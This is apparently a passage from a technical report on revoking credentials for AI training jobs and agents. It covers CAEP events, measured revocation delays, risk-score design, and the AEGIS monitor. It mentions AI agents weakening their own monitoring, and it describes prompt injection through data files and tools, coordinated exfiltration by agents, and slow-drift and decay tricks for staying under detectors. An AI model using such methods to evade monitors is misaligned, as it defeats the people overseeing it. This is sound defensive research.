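Lodderstedt and colleagues mentioned a third possibility, a direct channel between the issuer and the resource, which had no standard in 2013. It has one now. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains identity standards, announced final versions of the Shared Signals Framework and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP). The framework, which Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, set out, covers how systems exchange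 security events. CAEP defines the events themselves. Between a lab's identity service and its dataset store, the exchange works like this:

1. The store opens a stream with the identity service and chooses a delivery method. Under "push" the service sends each event as it happens, and under "poll" the store collects events at intervals.
2. Something changes. The service writes a message that identifies the subject and the event, and signs it.
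3. The store receives the message, checks the signature and finds the sessions or tokens concerned.
4. When the job next presents its token, the store refuses it even though it has not expired.

Polling is the default unless the store is configured otherwise, and a store that polls once a minute can add a delay of up to one minute.

Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, define eight events, including a revoked session, a changed credential, a changed claim inside a token and a changed risk level. They intend the events for "human or robotic users", so a training job can be the subject. When the fine-tuning job's risk score passes 70 on day 15, a simplified message might read:

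```
subject:         fine-tuning job j
event:           risk-level-change
previous level:  LOW
current level:   HIGH
time of event:   14:00:00
time of message: 14:02:48
```

Risk levels can only be low, medium or high, so the lab has to decide which level a score of 70 corresponds to. The two times can be used to measure delay, and are 168 seconds apart here, as in the specification's sample messages. The store decides how to respond to the event, and might cut off the job, limit it to certain files or do nothing.

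The other two changes in the running example are harder to express. When the engineer leaves on day 12, an administrator disables their account, and the identity service sends an event about the engineer. The job runs under its own workload identity, so its token is unaffected unless somebody has linked that identity to the engineer's account. The licence withdrawal on day 9 is not an identity event. The lab could write the licence status into the token and send a "token claims change" event, but it would have to build that connection itself.

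Products also vary in which events they handle. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a July draft, says that to work with others, a product must handle at least one of three events: a revoked session, a changed credential or a change in a device's compliance. The list does not include changes in risk level, so a buyer who wants those has to ask for them separately. The OpenID Foundation scheduled the final vote on the profile for 26 September to 10 October 2026 (*Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

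### What the documentation promises

Microsoft's implementation of CAEP, called continuous access evaluation (CAE), is the best documented. When a service such as Exchange Online refuses an unexpired token, it returns a "claims challenge" directing the client to get a new one from Entra ID. Client software has to be able to handle this challenge. A data loader that can't might keep retrying the old token while 4,096 GPUs sit idle.

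Microsoft lets CAE tokens last much longer than ordinary ones because events can now end access early. The table compares CAE tokens with other credentials that AI workloads commonly use. The Kubernetes row covers the tokens that this cluster-management system issues to running software. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) row covers role sessions, which give a workload a set of permissions for a limited time.

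| Credential | Usual lifetime | How to end access early | Delay after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ordinary access token | 1 hour by default | Refuse the next renewal | Up to the remaining lifetime |
| Microsoft, CAE token for a user | Up to 28 hours | Entra ID notifies the service | Up to 15 minutes; none for network-location rules |
| Microsoft, CAE token for a workload | No separate figure | Disable or delete the identity, or mark it high-risk | "Instant", for Microsoft Graph only |
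| SPIRE certificate | 1 hour by default | Delete the registration entry | Up to the remaining lifetime |
| SPIRE signed token | 5 minutes by default | Delete the registration entry | Up to the remaining lifetime |
| Kubernetes service-account token | 1 hour if the request sets no lifetime; minimum 10 minutes | Delete the pod or account it belongs to | Short at the Kubernetes server; up to the remaining lifetime at services that check only the signature |
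| AWS role session | 1 hour by default; 15 minutes to 12 hours | Add a rule denying sessions issued before a chosen time | Until the new rule reaches every AWS service |

The SPIRE, Kubernetes and AWS figures are long-standing defaults. Operators can change them and should confirm them for the version they run. The AWS method leaves the credential valid but removes its permissions, which has the same effect as revoking it because AWS services check permissions at each request.

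The workload row is the important one for AI, and its coverage is quite limited. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature applies only to requests sent to Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface to its directory and office data. It covers service principals (Entra ID's records of applications) that belong to an organisation's own software, but not managed identities, which Azure creates and manages for software running on its cloud. A training job that used a managed identity to read from Azure Storage would be excluded because of both its identity type and the service it calls.

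Revoking a token also achieves little if the workload can immediately get another. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks an application as compromised, which causes Entra ID to revoke its access. To prevent people from signing in to it again, an administrator also needs a policy that blocks risky applications.

Changes to group membership or access policy can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange Online, although Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. If a lab controls access to a project by group, removing someone from the group could therefore take effect much more slowly than disabling their account. Microsoft suggests revoking the user's sessions when the change is urgent.

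### How long revocation took in tests

ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), the white paper behind the blog post, contains independent measurements of CAE. The tester obtained a CAE token for a test user, triggered an event by hand and tried the token every ten seconds until the service refused it. The tests covered eight kinds of event at four services, with three runs of each. The ranges for five of the events were:

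| Event | Microsoft Graph | Exchange Online | SharePoint Online | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account deleted | 10–20 s | 40–90 s | 10–30 s | 20–90 s |
| Account disabled | 20 s–2 min | 1 min 50 s–5 min 10 s | 10–30 s | 20 s |
| Administrator revokes refresh tokens | 50 s–5 min | 2 min 50 s–5 min | 20–30 s | 10–20 s |
| High user risk | 2 min 40 s–5 min | 2 min 50 s–5 min 20 s | 2 min 20 s–3 min 30 s | 2 min 10 s–2 min 40 s |
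| Use from a forbidden network | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s | 0 s |

The slowest result was 5 minutes 20 seconds, well within the 15 minutes Microsoft documents. Network-location rules take effect immediately because the service already has a copy of the rule and can check where the request comes from. High-risk events take longer because Entra ID must first process the risk. Many of the slow results were around five minutes, which ERNW attributes to some internal process.

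Three runs per combination are too few to establish a reliable maximum, and the method probably understates the delay. The script stopped at the first refusal, but ERNW noticed that some services accepted further requests after refusing one, presumably because the requests were spread across several servers and the revocation had not reached all of them. An attacker would only need to find a server that the revocation had not yet reached.

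ERNW also found that when the test user was already at high risk, a second high-risk event had not revoked the token after 20 minutes. The same might happen with a workload that was flagged earlier and never cleared, though ERNW did not test workload identities.

Limited coverage was a bigger problem than speed. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 Microsoft services and found support for Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) in 33 of them (about 4.5%), including Azure DevOps, which hosts source code. The tests did not identify support in Azure Storage or in Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords and keys. A training job is likely to need both services. Only seven of the 33 services issued tokens with the extended 28-hour lifetime, so it is less common in practice than the documentation might suggest.

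Even where a service supports CAE, a client gets a CAE token only if it requests one. Unless other controls tie the refresh token to a device, an attacker who steals it could request an ordinary access token, which CAE events don't revoke. ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications requested ordinary tokens fairly often.

*Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals*, an undated article on michev.info, describes the closest thing to an independent test of workload revocation. The tester deleted the service principal of Graph Explorer, a Microsoft testing tool, but the token kept working for up to 24 hours after its issue. Microsoft lists deletion as an event that continuous access evaluation supports. The result may be because the token belonged to a user signed in through the application and not to the application itself, but the tester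 did not establish the cause. Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since.

These measurements cover one company's services. The delays for SPIRE, Kubernetes and AWS in the earlier table follow from how those systems work, and an operator who depends on those delays should time a revocation on their own cluster.

### Working out the exposure window

An identity system can only start withdrawing access after somebody or something has noticed a problem and decided to act. The full exposure window is:

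```
exposure window = detection time
                + decision time
                + time until every enforcement point stops
                  honouring the credential
```

Because the last term covers every service, the slowest one determines its length. If Teams refuses a token after 10 seconds but Exchange accepts it for five minutes, the last term is five minutes.

Suppose the fine-tuning job's risk score passes 70 on day 15, the monitoring system takes ten minutes to report it, and the engineer on duty takes five minutes to decide to end the job's access to the dataset. The table shows the worst case under each method, including the GPU-hours the job could use before the store refuses it. In each case, the workers renewed their tokens just before the decision, and the issuer grants no more renewals.

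| Method | Last term | Exposure window | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour tokens, expiry only | 60 min | 75 min | 5,120 |
| Five-minute tokens, expiry only | 5 min | 20 min | 1,365 |
| Introspection at every read | About 0 | 15 min | 1,024 |
| Introspection, answers kept for 5 minutes | 5 min | 20 min | 1,365 |
| Push, at Microsoft's documented limit | 15 min | 30 min | 2,048 |
| Push, but the event never arrives, 28-hour token | 28 hours | 28 h 15 min | 115,712 |

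Push revocation compares well with one-hour tokens if the event arrives, but is far worse if it does not. Microsoft says that longer tokens make applications more stable without weakening security, but this holds only if the event list covers whatever goes wrong and the event is delivered. For a training job, combining push with tokens of an hour or less would be safer, because a lost event would then leave access open for at most an hour instead of a day.

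The method of withdrawing access matters much less when detection is slow. If the licence notice sits unread for two days, as in the earlier example, access continues for about 49 hours with one-hour tokens. Five-minute tokens would shorten that by 55 minutes, or less than 2%. A lab in this position should first make sure somebody reads the notices promptly.

A legitimate job and a thief can also lose access at different times. Workers in a large training run usually proceed in step, so the whole job stalls soon after one worker fails to get its data. If the workers' tokens expire at different times, the job might stall within a few minutes of the decision to withdraw access. A thief who copied the newest token can keep using it elsewhere until it expires, nearly an hour after the decision.

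### Renewal load and issuer outages

Shorter tokens mean more work for the issuer. If each of the 4,096 workers has its own token and renews it at expiry, the average load is:

```
one-hour tokens:     4,096 / 3,600 s ≈  1.1 requests per second
five-minute tokens:  4,096 /   300 s ≈ 13.7 requests per second
```

A well-built identity service should be able to handle either load. Introspection can require many more queries. If each worker reads from the store once a second, checking every read takes 4,096 queries a second. Caching each answer for five minutes reduces this to 13.7 queries a second, with the same load and worst-case delay as five-minute tokens. With push, the load depends on the number of events and services, and the number of workers hardly matters.

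The averages assume that renewals are spread evenly, but a scheduler starts all the workers of a training job at about the same time. With one-hour tokens, all 4,096 workers may then request renewal in the same second. An issuer that can handle 200 requests a second would need about 20 seconds to clear the queue, or longer if workers time out and retry. The usual remedy is to randomise renewal times. Entra ID varies the lifetime of ordinary tokens between 60 and 90 minutes, and a client can pick a random moment to renew before expiry.

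Early renewal also helps during an outage. Suppose the issuer goes down for ten minutes. If workers with one-hour tokens renew at expiry, about 683 of them will lose access, and the first could stall the whole job within seconds. If they renew halfway through the token's life, every worker has at least 30 minutes left when the outage starts, so nobody loses access. Renewing halfway doubles the average load to about 2.3 requests a second. With five-minute tokens, early renewal guarantees only two and a half minutes of access, so the job still stalls. This is a good argument for longer tokens, and Microsoft makes it for CAE, where an application whose token has 12 hours left can keep working when renewals fail.

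### Fail-open or fail-closed

During an outage, a store that relies on expiry will by default keep accepting tokens until they expire. A store that relies on introspection gets no answer to its query, so the operator has to decide in advance whether it then allows or denies access.

When push delivery breaks, a store tends to keep granting access by default. An hour without events could mean that nothing has happened or that the connection has failed. The interoperability profile addresses this by requiring a verification service, through which the store can request a test event. Requesting one every minute would reveal a broken stream soon after it failed. The store could then switch to introspection or accept only recently issued tokens.

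Failing closed can waste a lot of a training job's computing time. If the software waits and retries, the job loses only the time the outage lasts. But if a refused read crashes the job, it restarts from its last checkpoint, and a job on 4,096 GPUs that saves every four hours could lose up to 16,384 GPU-hours of work. Engineers should test how their data loader handles refused reads before they rely on refusals.

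It probably makes sense to decide separately for each kind of access what happens when the decision service is unavailable. A lab might let a running job keep reading its usual dataset for 15 minutes without a fresh decision, because an error there does limited harm, but immediately refuse any new download of model weights. The 15 minutes then count towards the exposure window, and an attacker who can take down the decision service can use them too.

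### What the job keeps after its token is gone

Revocation takes effect only when some component checks the token again. Several things that a training job depends on don't involve another check.

Some services check a token only when a connection opens, so revoking access may have no effect until the connection closes. Microsoft documents a version of this in its office software. When several people are editing a document together, a user whose access has been revoked may still have it until they close the document or the application. Administrators can limit such sessions to 15 minutes with a network-location policy. A dataset store needs a similar limit, or a way to find and close a revoked identity's connections.

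Clusters often mount a shared file system on each machine so that training code can read remote files as if they were local. If the file system checks credentials only when a machine mounts it, revoking a job's token does not stop later reads. An administrator has to unmount the storage or change the permissions on the file server, and unmounting it abruptly may crash other jobs on the same machines.

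Revoking access has no effect on a dataset that a job has already copied to local disks, or on model weights that somebody has downloaded. Someone has to delete the copies or stop whatever is using them.

A job can keep using the data and weights it holds in memory after its access is revoked. An inference service that loaded a model on Monday can still use it to answer requests on Friday, even if the model repository revoked the service's access on Tuesday. The service also keeps any passwords or keys it fetched earlier, which work until the services that accept them change them.

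## Risk scores as a trigger for revocation

In the running example, the licence withdrawal and the engineer's departure are facts that somebody can look up, but the fine-tuning job's risk score is an estimate. An organisation that revokes access based on a score needs to know how often the score misses an attack and how often it flags harmless work.

### From sharing more to cutting access

Researchers originally proposed risk scores as a way to grant access that fixed rules refused. In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, criticised the system for classifying secrets. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) summarises JASON's argument that an organisation should decide how much risk it can accept and then share information until it reaches that level. JASON called minimising risk "the wrong metric", since the only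 way to eliminate risk is to stop all operations.

Risk-adaptable access control, or RAdAC, also takes into account how badly someone needs the information. McGraw (2009), in *Risk Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a set of slides from the US National Security Agency, asks whether accomplishing a mission matters more than preserving security controls. A paper with almost the same title, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, describes the decision roughly like this:

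1. The system estimates the risk from the people, equipment and surroundings involved, and combines these into a composite risk.
2. It compares the estimates with the levels that policy allows.
3. If the risk is acceptable, it grants access, though policy may first require proof that the requester needs the information.
4. If the risk is too high, it checks whether policy lets an urgent need override it. A supervisor might have to confirm the need.
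5. It records the decision and uses it to improve later ones.

With such a policy, troops under heavy fire might receive information that the system would normally withhold. The paper leaves the risk calculation as an open problem and puts full implementation at 2016 or later.

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, worked out one such calculation. Multi-level security is the military scheme in which people have clearance levels and documents have sensitivity levels. Cheng and colleagues define the risk of letting someone read a document as:

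```
risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure
```

The probability combines the chance that the reader gives in to temptation with the chance that they let something slip. In their example there are ten levels, and the first of these chances for a reader cleared to level 5 is:

| Document's level | Conventional rule | Chance of a deliberate leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Allow | 5.6% |
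| 6 | Deny | 26.9% |
| 7 | Deny | Almost 100% |

The conventional rule treats levels 6 and 7 alike, although the estimated risks are very different. Cheng and colleagues instead set two boundaries. The system allows access below the "soft" boundary and refuses it above the "hard" one. Between the two, it allows access with precautions such as extra auditing, and deducts the excess risk from the user's personal risk budget. A hedge fund manager could then look up a few sensitive stocks without getting permanent access to all of them.

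Cheng and colleagues admit that the probabilities are guesses, but argue that every access policy is a guess about future behaviour. That seems right, although a guess written as 26.9% can look more reliable than it is. They applied the score only to people, while programs in System S, the IBM data-analysis system where they built their prototype, remained under fixed rules.

### A weighted score

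Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, propose a score for AI agents as part of their Machine Identity Governance Taxonomy, published in April. It combines the sensitivity of the data, how hard the action is to undo, how far the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour, and how well it fits the assigned task. Each organisation chooses its own weights. With weights invented for illustration, and every attribute on a scale from 0 to 1, the formula could be:

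```
score = 100 × (0.3 × sensitivity + 0.2 × irreversibility
             + 0.3 × deviation   + 0.2 × task mismatch)

restrict access if score ≥ 70
```

Here are three requests that the fine-tuning job might make:

| Request | Sensitivity | Irreversibility | Deviation | Task mismatch | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a checkpoint to the usual repository | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Send a checkpoint to an unknown outside server | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 85 |
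| Search another team's log files | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60 |

The log search is unrelated to the job's task and could be an attacker's attempt to find passwords. It still scores below 70 because its low values for sensitivity and irreversibility offset the high ones.

Taking the maximum avoids this averaging. *A Requirement-Based Framework for Engineering Adaptive Authentication* (2026) calculates a separate risk for each kind of attack, as likelihood multiplied by harm, and uses the largest as the total. This method makes sense only if each number is already a risk. Taking the maximum of the four attributes above would flag every checkpoint the job saves, because the weights are always sensitive.

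In Kurtz and Krawiecka's system, a high risk score triggers an intent check instead of cutting access immediately. A small AI model compares the request with the written description of the agent's task. If the request fits, the system may only log it in more detail; otherwise, it refuses the request or asks a person. The checking model has to run separately from the agent, because text that has hijacked the agent could also mislead a checker that reads it.

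The checker's accuracy also depends heavily on what it reads. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as automated approvers. The models caught 98% of attacks when trusted software described the action, but only 30% when the agent described it. With the trusted description, they also refused 16% of harmless near misses.

The intent check also has a gap, because it applies only to requests above the threshold. The log search scores 60, which is too low to trigger the check that would most easily catch it. Kurtz and Krawiecka call their attributes, weights and thresholds provisional and say the model needs testing in controlled deployments.

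### Letting the score fall again

A suspicious event usually tells an organisation less as time passes. A simple way to represent this is to halve the event's contribution at regular intervals:

```
score after t hours = baseline + points × (1/2)^(t / half-life)
```

Suppose the fine-tuning job has a baseline of 30, and an unusual read adds 50 points with a half-life of 12 hours. The score jumps to 80 and the system cuts the job's access. With a single threshold of 70, the job would get its access back in just under four hours, even if nobody had investigated.

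A separate, lower threshold for restoring access gives people more time. If the system waits for the score to fall below 40, the job stays restricted for about 28 hours. Without a gap between the thresholds, a score that wavered between 69 and 71 would also repeatedly cut and restore access, and the job might crash each time.

The risk score added by some events should not decay over time. A stolen signing key is just as dangerous a week later if nobody has replaced it, so the restriction should stay until someone confirms that the problem is fixed.

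The value of what the job can reach may change too. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extended the Fuzzy MLS approach to information whose sensitivity is uncertain or varies over time. A checkpoint from day 20 is probably worth more to a thief than one from day 1, so the same download could deserve a higher risk score late in the run.

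### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, May 2026) describes Google's planned successor to BeyondCorp. BeyondCorp decides whether someone may use an application, while the new system would decide whether to allow each action on each piece of data. Fixed rules would provide a "floor" of basic security, and AI systems would use behaviour and context to identify actions that seem unusual or risky and make them harder to carry out.

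In their main example, an employee uses an AI agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports:

1. SalesGenie tries to open a highly confidential strategy document.
2. The employee and the agent both have valid identities and certificates, so the BeyondCorp check passes.
3. Beyond Zero looks up attributes that it computed earlier. The employee works on regional accounts and has recently tried to reach data unrelated to that work. Normally only the strategy and finance teams use the document.
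4. A rule requires a relevant work assignment for such documents. The employee has none, so the system issues two challenges: the employee must confirm that they intended the access, and the team that owns the document must approve it.
5. A slower analysis examines the employee's recent activity. If the challenges fail and the analysis finds signs of data theft, the system contains the employee, which means it revokes some or all of their access.

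AI models compute the attributes in advance from personnel records, project assignments and document contents, because a full AI analysis during a request would take too long. This makes each decision fast but dependent on how recently the system updated the attributes.

A containment is harder to lift than a challenge. The employee can sometimes end a containment by passing a challenge, but in other cases the security team may first interview the employee and their manager. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to make nearly all containment decisions automatically, with people reviewing only a tiny percentage.

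*Beyond Zero* is a design paper and reports no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measurement of delay. Its sample challenges, which include touching a security key, taking a selfie and asking a manager, are also hard to apply to unattended workloads because they need a person to respond. For SalesGenie, the employee who prompted the agent can do so. A training job running at 3 a.m. on day 15 has no user prompting it, and in the running example the engineer who launched it left three days earlier.

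A job can answer some challenges itself. It could produce fresh attestation, though a hijacked agent might pass that test too. It could also write a justification, but a language model can write a plausible one for almost anything. It is probably better to name a team in advance that answers for the job at any hour, and to specify what happens to the job until the team responds.

### What field studies measured

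The best measurements of risk scores come from websites that score each login and ask for further proof, such as an emailed code, when the score is high. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) studied a login service run by the Norwegian telecommunications company Telenor, using data on 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts over a year.

The score compares how often a feature, such as an internet address or browser, appears in all users' logins with how often it appears in this user's logins. If 0.01% of all logins come from one address but half of Anna's do, that address makes her login look much safer. An address that Anna has never used makes her login look riskier.

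Wiefling and colleagues replayed the legitimate logins and tested the score against attackers who already had the right password. Some attackers were simulations. Others were replays of 87 real account takeovers that Telenor's security team had identified. The table gives results for users with 12 earlier logins:

| Attacker | Detected | Median user faces an extra check |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, knows the user's location, device and browser | 99.5% | Every 2.4 logins |
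| Simulated, same knowledge | 98% | Every 6 logins |
| Real takeovers | 94% (82 of 87) | Every login |
| Real takeovers | 83% (72 of 87) | Every 1.7 logins |
| Real takeovers | 78% (68 of 87) | Every 6 logins |

The real takeovers were much harder to detect than the simulated attacks. Increasing the number caught from 68 to 72 meant checking the median user at more than half of their logins instead of one in six. Even the 78% detection rate may be too high, because the sample contains only takeovers that the security team noticed.

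*What's in Score for Website Users* (2021), an earlier study of a website with 780 users, found that one stored login per user was enough for a stable system that blocked over 99.45% of simulated targeted attackers. At Telenor, blocking 99.5% required eight stored logins per user. Wiefling and colleagues still consider the two services broadly similar.

Regular behaviour is easier to score, and this finding probably carries over to AI workloads. When the system blocked 99% of targeted attackers, it checked the average daily user at every fourth login, but checked people who logged in weekly or less at almost every login. A data loader that reads the same files in the same way all day is more regular than any person. But a new training job with new code has no history, and engineers may change what it does halfway through the run.

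The features carry over less well to AI workloads. NIST's *Risk Adaptive (Adaptable) Access Control* definition lists the strength of the login method and the user's physical location among the things a system might measure. These reveal little about a job that always runs in the same cluster with the same certificate. The job's file accesses, network connections and use of credentials would be more informative, but Telenor's figures do not show how well a score based on them would work.

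Speed could also be a problem. Wiefling and colleagues needed about 5.6 seconds to score one login against the full history, and about 0.2 seconds after they optimised the calculation. That is acceptable for a login, but if 4,096 workers each read from a dataset once a second, scoring every read at 0.2 seconds of processor time would keep about 820 cores busy. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* raises a similar concern about fuzzy-logic scores. A lab would probably score the job every minute or so and let the enforcement point look up the latest result.

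Insider-threat detection and behaviour analytics, which looks for unusual activity after login, are closer to what a lab needs for a running job, but they are harder to evaluate. Confirmed insider cases are rare and employers seldom publish their logs, so researchers often use synthetic ones. A detection rate measured that way depends heavily on how realistic the simulated employees and attackers are.

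### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose a lab's systems make 100,000 checks a day, 10 of which involve something malicious. The detector catches 95% of malicious cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones:

```
true alerts:    10 × 0.95       =   9.5
false alerts:   99,990 × 0.001  ≈ 100
share correct:  9.5 / 109.5     ≈   9%
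```

About ten in every eleven alerts are false. Catching every attack would barely help, because only 10 of 110 alerts, or 9%, would be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share of true alerts to almost half.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also optimistic compared with the login study, where the setting that caught 78% of real takeovers gave the median user an extra check at about 17% of logins. At those rates, the same 100,000 checks would produce about 8 true alerts and 16,700 false ones. That is tolerable on a website, where entering a code takes a few seconds, but a lab could not stop a training job that often.

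A second check can remove many of the false alerts. If it had the same error rates as the language models with trusted descriptions, it would keep 9.3 of the 9.5 true alerts and 16 of the 100 false ones, so about 37% of the remaining alerts would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same faulty log, the second will tend to repeat the first one's errors.

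Checking a job more often shortens the exposure window when a licence ends, but it can also make an unreliable risk score much more disruptive. Suppose a harmless 21-day job is scored once an hour, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. If the errors are independent, the job has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm before it finishes. With a check every minute, it would have about 30. Real errors tend to come in clusters, so the number of separate interruptions would probably be lower.

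Requiring several high scores in a row would reduce these interruptions. With checks every minute, requiring three high scores would add two minutes to the exposure window, which seems acceptable for most permissions. This requirement would help little if the same unusual but harmless activity raised all three scores.

### How a score fails

Many detectors keep updating their baseline for normal behaviour, which a patient attacker can exploit through slow drift. Suppose a detector flags any day on which a job reads 50% more data than its average over the previous week. An attacker who controls the job increases its reading by 5% a day. Each day's total is only about 21% above the previous week's average, so the detector raises no alarm, but after 20 days the job is reading 2.7 times as much as at the start.

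Decay creates a similar opening. With a baseline of 30 and a half-life of 12 hours, an attacker could do something worth 10 points every 12 hours, or 42 times in 21 days, without ever pushing the score above 50. A risk budget like the one in Fuzzy MLS would catch this if the charges did not decay, because the fourth action would bring the total to 70. Cheng and colleagues suggest that repeated accesses should accumulate risk for a similar reason, since many pieces of information that look harmless can be sensitive together. However, a long, legitimate job will also use up its budget eventually, and someone will have to renew it.

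The login score missed 19 of the 87 real takeovers at the setting that bothered users least. A risk score would also miss a hijacked job that reads only the data it usually reads, and lowering the threshold would mostly add false alarms. Limiting the job's normal permissions is a better defence because it reduces what normal-looking misuse can achieve.

**Missing signals.** When a monitor stops reporting, it is dangerous for a scoring system to treat the missing value as zero. In the earlier example, sending a checkpoint to an unknown server scored 85. If the monitor that measures deviation fails and the system counts deviation as zero, the score drops to 61 and the transfer goes ahead. Dividing by the combined weight of the remaining three attributes gives 87, which is much safer. A missing signal is also suspicious, particularly since AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring.

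An attacker may want to make a harmless job look dangerous, and one version of the login score shows how they could. It uses the number of failed logins on an account to estimate the chance that the user is under attack, so anyone who knows the username can raise the score by entering wrong passwords. Wiefling and colleagues found that including this data improved detection of the real takeovers at most settings, but led to more unnecessary checks when the system had to block the simulated attackers. They advise using it with great caution.

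An attacker might use the same trick against a training job by sending failed requests in its name, or by planting text in its dataset that a security scanner recognises as an attack. If a high score stops the job automatically, the attacker can shut down 4,096 GPUs without breaking into any of them. Shajari's authority-denial attack, described earlier, works the same way. A sensible defence is to give little weight to signals that an outsider can produce without the job's credentials, and never to stop a job on those signals alone.

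A lab can avoid some of these problems by using explicit rules instead of a score to trigger revocation, as a system called AEGIS does. Rules are easier to test and explain, but they catch only behaviour that the people who wrote them anticipated.

### Automatic cut-off or human review

The best argument for automatic cut-off is speed. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in 160 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, and a reviewer might need longer than that to open the alert and work out which job it concerns. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that malicious users may do damage before anyone acts to limit it.

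Reviewers also struggle with volume. At ten minutes each, the 110 alerts in the base-rate example would take more than 18 hours a day. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that attackers may flood reviewers with requests until the reviewers stop paying attention, which is one reason their design tries the intent check first.

The argument for human review is that most alerts are false and some stops are very expensive. A reviewer can find out that strange network traffic came from a planned upgrade, or that a job is reading new files because a researcher changed the experiment that morning. This information may not be available to the scoring system. A reviewer might also notice that an attacker is trying to make a job look suspicious so that it gets stopped, whereas an automatic rule would stop it.

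None of the four attributes in Kurtz and Krawiecka's score represents what the organisation loses by refusing a request, which RAdAC considers as operational need. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes this loss into account. It calculates the risk that remains after someone logs in, then looks for restrictions that reduce that risk while keeping essential operations available. For instance, a doctor who logs in from an ambulance over insecure Wi-Fi could still read the patient's record and order tests, but might be unable to manage appointments or print reports.

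Alnour and colleagues point out that the system cannot tell a hijacked session from a legitimate one, so every restriction affects the attacker and the doctor alike. They therefore calculate several options and leave the choice to administrators, who can approve a set of restrictions in advance for each situation. In all six modelled scenarios from healthcare and industrial control, the method balanced risk and lost functionality better than least-privilege role-based rules, and in five it also did better than attribute-based rules. The results come from the researchers' own model, with no real attacks or patients.

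The approach suits a training job well because removing some of its permissions disrupts it far more than removing others. Blocking transfers to unknown servers barely affects a legitimate fine-tuning job, and a mistaken transfer could be irreversible, so the system should block them automatically even on weak evidence. Taking away the GPUs is disruptive and rarely urgent once the job can no longer send anything out, so a person can decide. Removing access to the dataset falls between the two, so the system might pause new reads for ten minutes while the responsible team investigates, provided the data loader can wait without crashing.

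The lab also has to decide what happens if nobody answers within the ten minutes. If access returns automatically, an attacker only has to wait, or strike when the team is asleep. If the pause continues, a false alarm at 3 a.m. could idle the GPUs until morning. The split suggested earlier for outages of the decision service would work here too. The lab would restore access to the usual dataset, with outside transfers still blocked, but hold any new download of weights until somebody answers.

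## Experiments on detecting and stopping running jobs

A lab that plans to pause or end a suspicious job needs software to detect the behaviour and carry out the response, and both steps take time. AEGIS is a prototype that does both for AI agents on shared scientific clusters. It targets what *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) calls the hijacked authorised agent, which has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. The cluster has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to a language model, and the agent can use that connection to send out stolen data.

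### How AEGIS checks a job

AEGIS compares each agent's behaviour with a profile of what it may do. The profile covers files, network connections, tools, running time and memory, and the sharing of data between projects or agents. An operator can write it by hand, start from a template or have a language model draft it from the task description. For an agent that runs the fine-tuning job, part of a profile might read:

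```
read:      /data/licensed_set
write:     /checkpoints/job_j
connect:   model repository, logging service
send out:  at most 50 MB a day
run:       python, approved tools only
```

AEGIS then works like this:

1. It signs the profile and binds it to the job's number in Slurm, a widely used cluster scheduler, so that an attacker cannot substitute a looser one.
2. On each machine, a monitor watches six system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The calls open, read and write files, connect to network addresses, send data and start programs. The monitor uses eBPF, a way of running small checking programs inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system.
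3. Every second, the monitor signs a report of what the agent did and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier also issues random challenges, so that nobody can hold reports back unnoticed.
4. The verifier compares the report with the profile. It also looks across agents, and raises an alert if one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards without permission to share.
5. If it finds a violation, AEGIS asks Slurm for a response that depends on the severity.

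| Severity | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Limit the agent's processor time and memory |
| Moderate | Revoke its access to files |
| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and revoke its credentials |

The signed reports are a form of attestation, but they describe what the agent did and not just which software is running.

### What the tests found

Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack. In three of them, an attacker hid instructions in a data file, in a temporary folder that two users' jobs shared, or in a compromised tool. In the fourth, a coordinated attack, one agent left stolen data in a shared folder and another sent it out.

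AEGIS detected every attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds, and raised no alerts during 42 harmless actions. Li and colleagues also ran simpler defences on recordings of the same attacks. Scanning network traffic for leaks, auditing file access and strict sandboxing each caught two of the four attacks, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately caught none.

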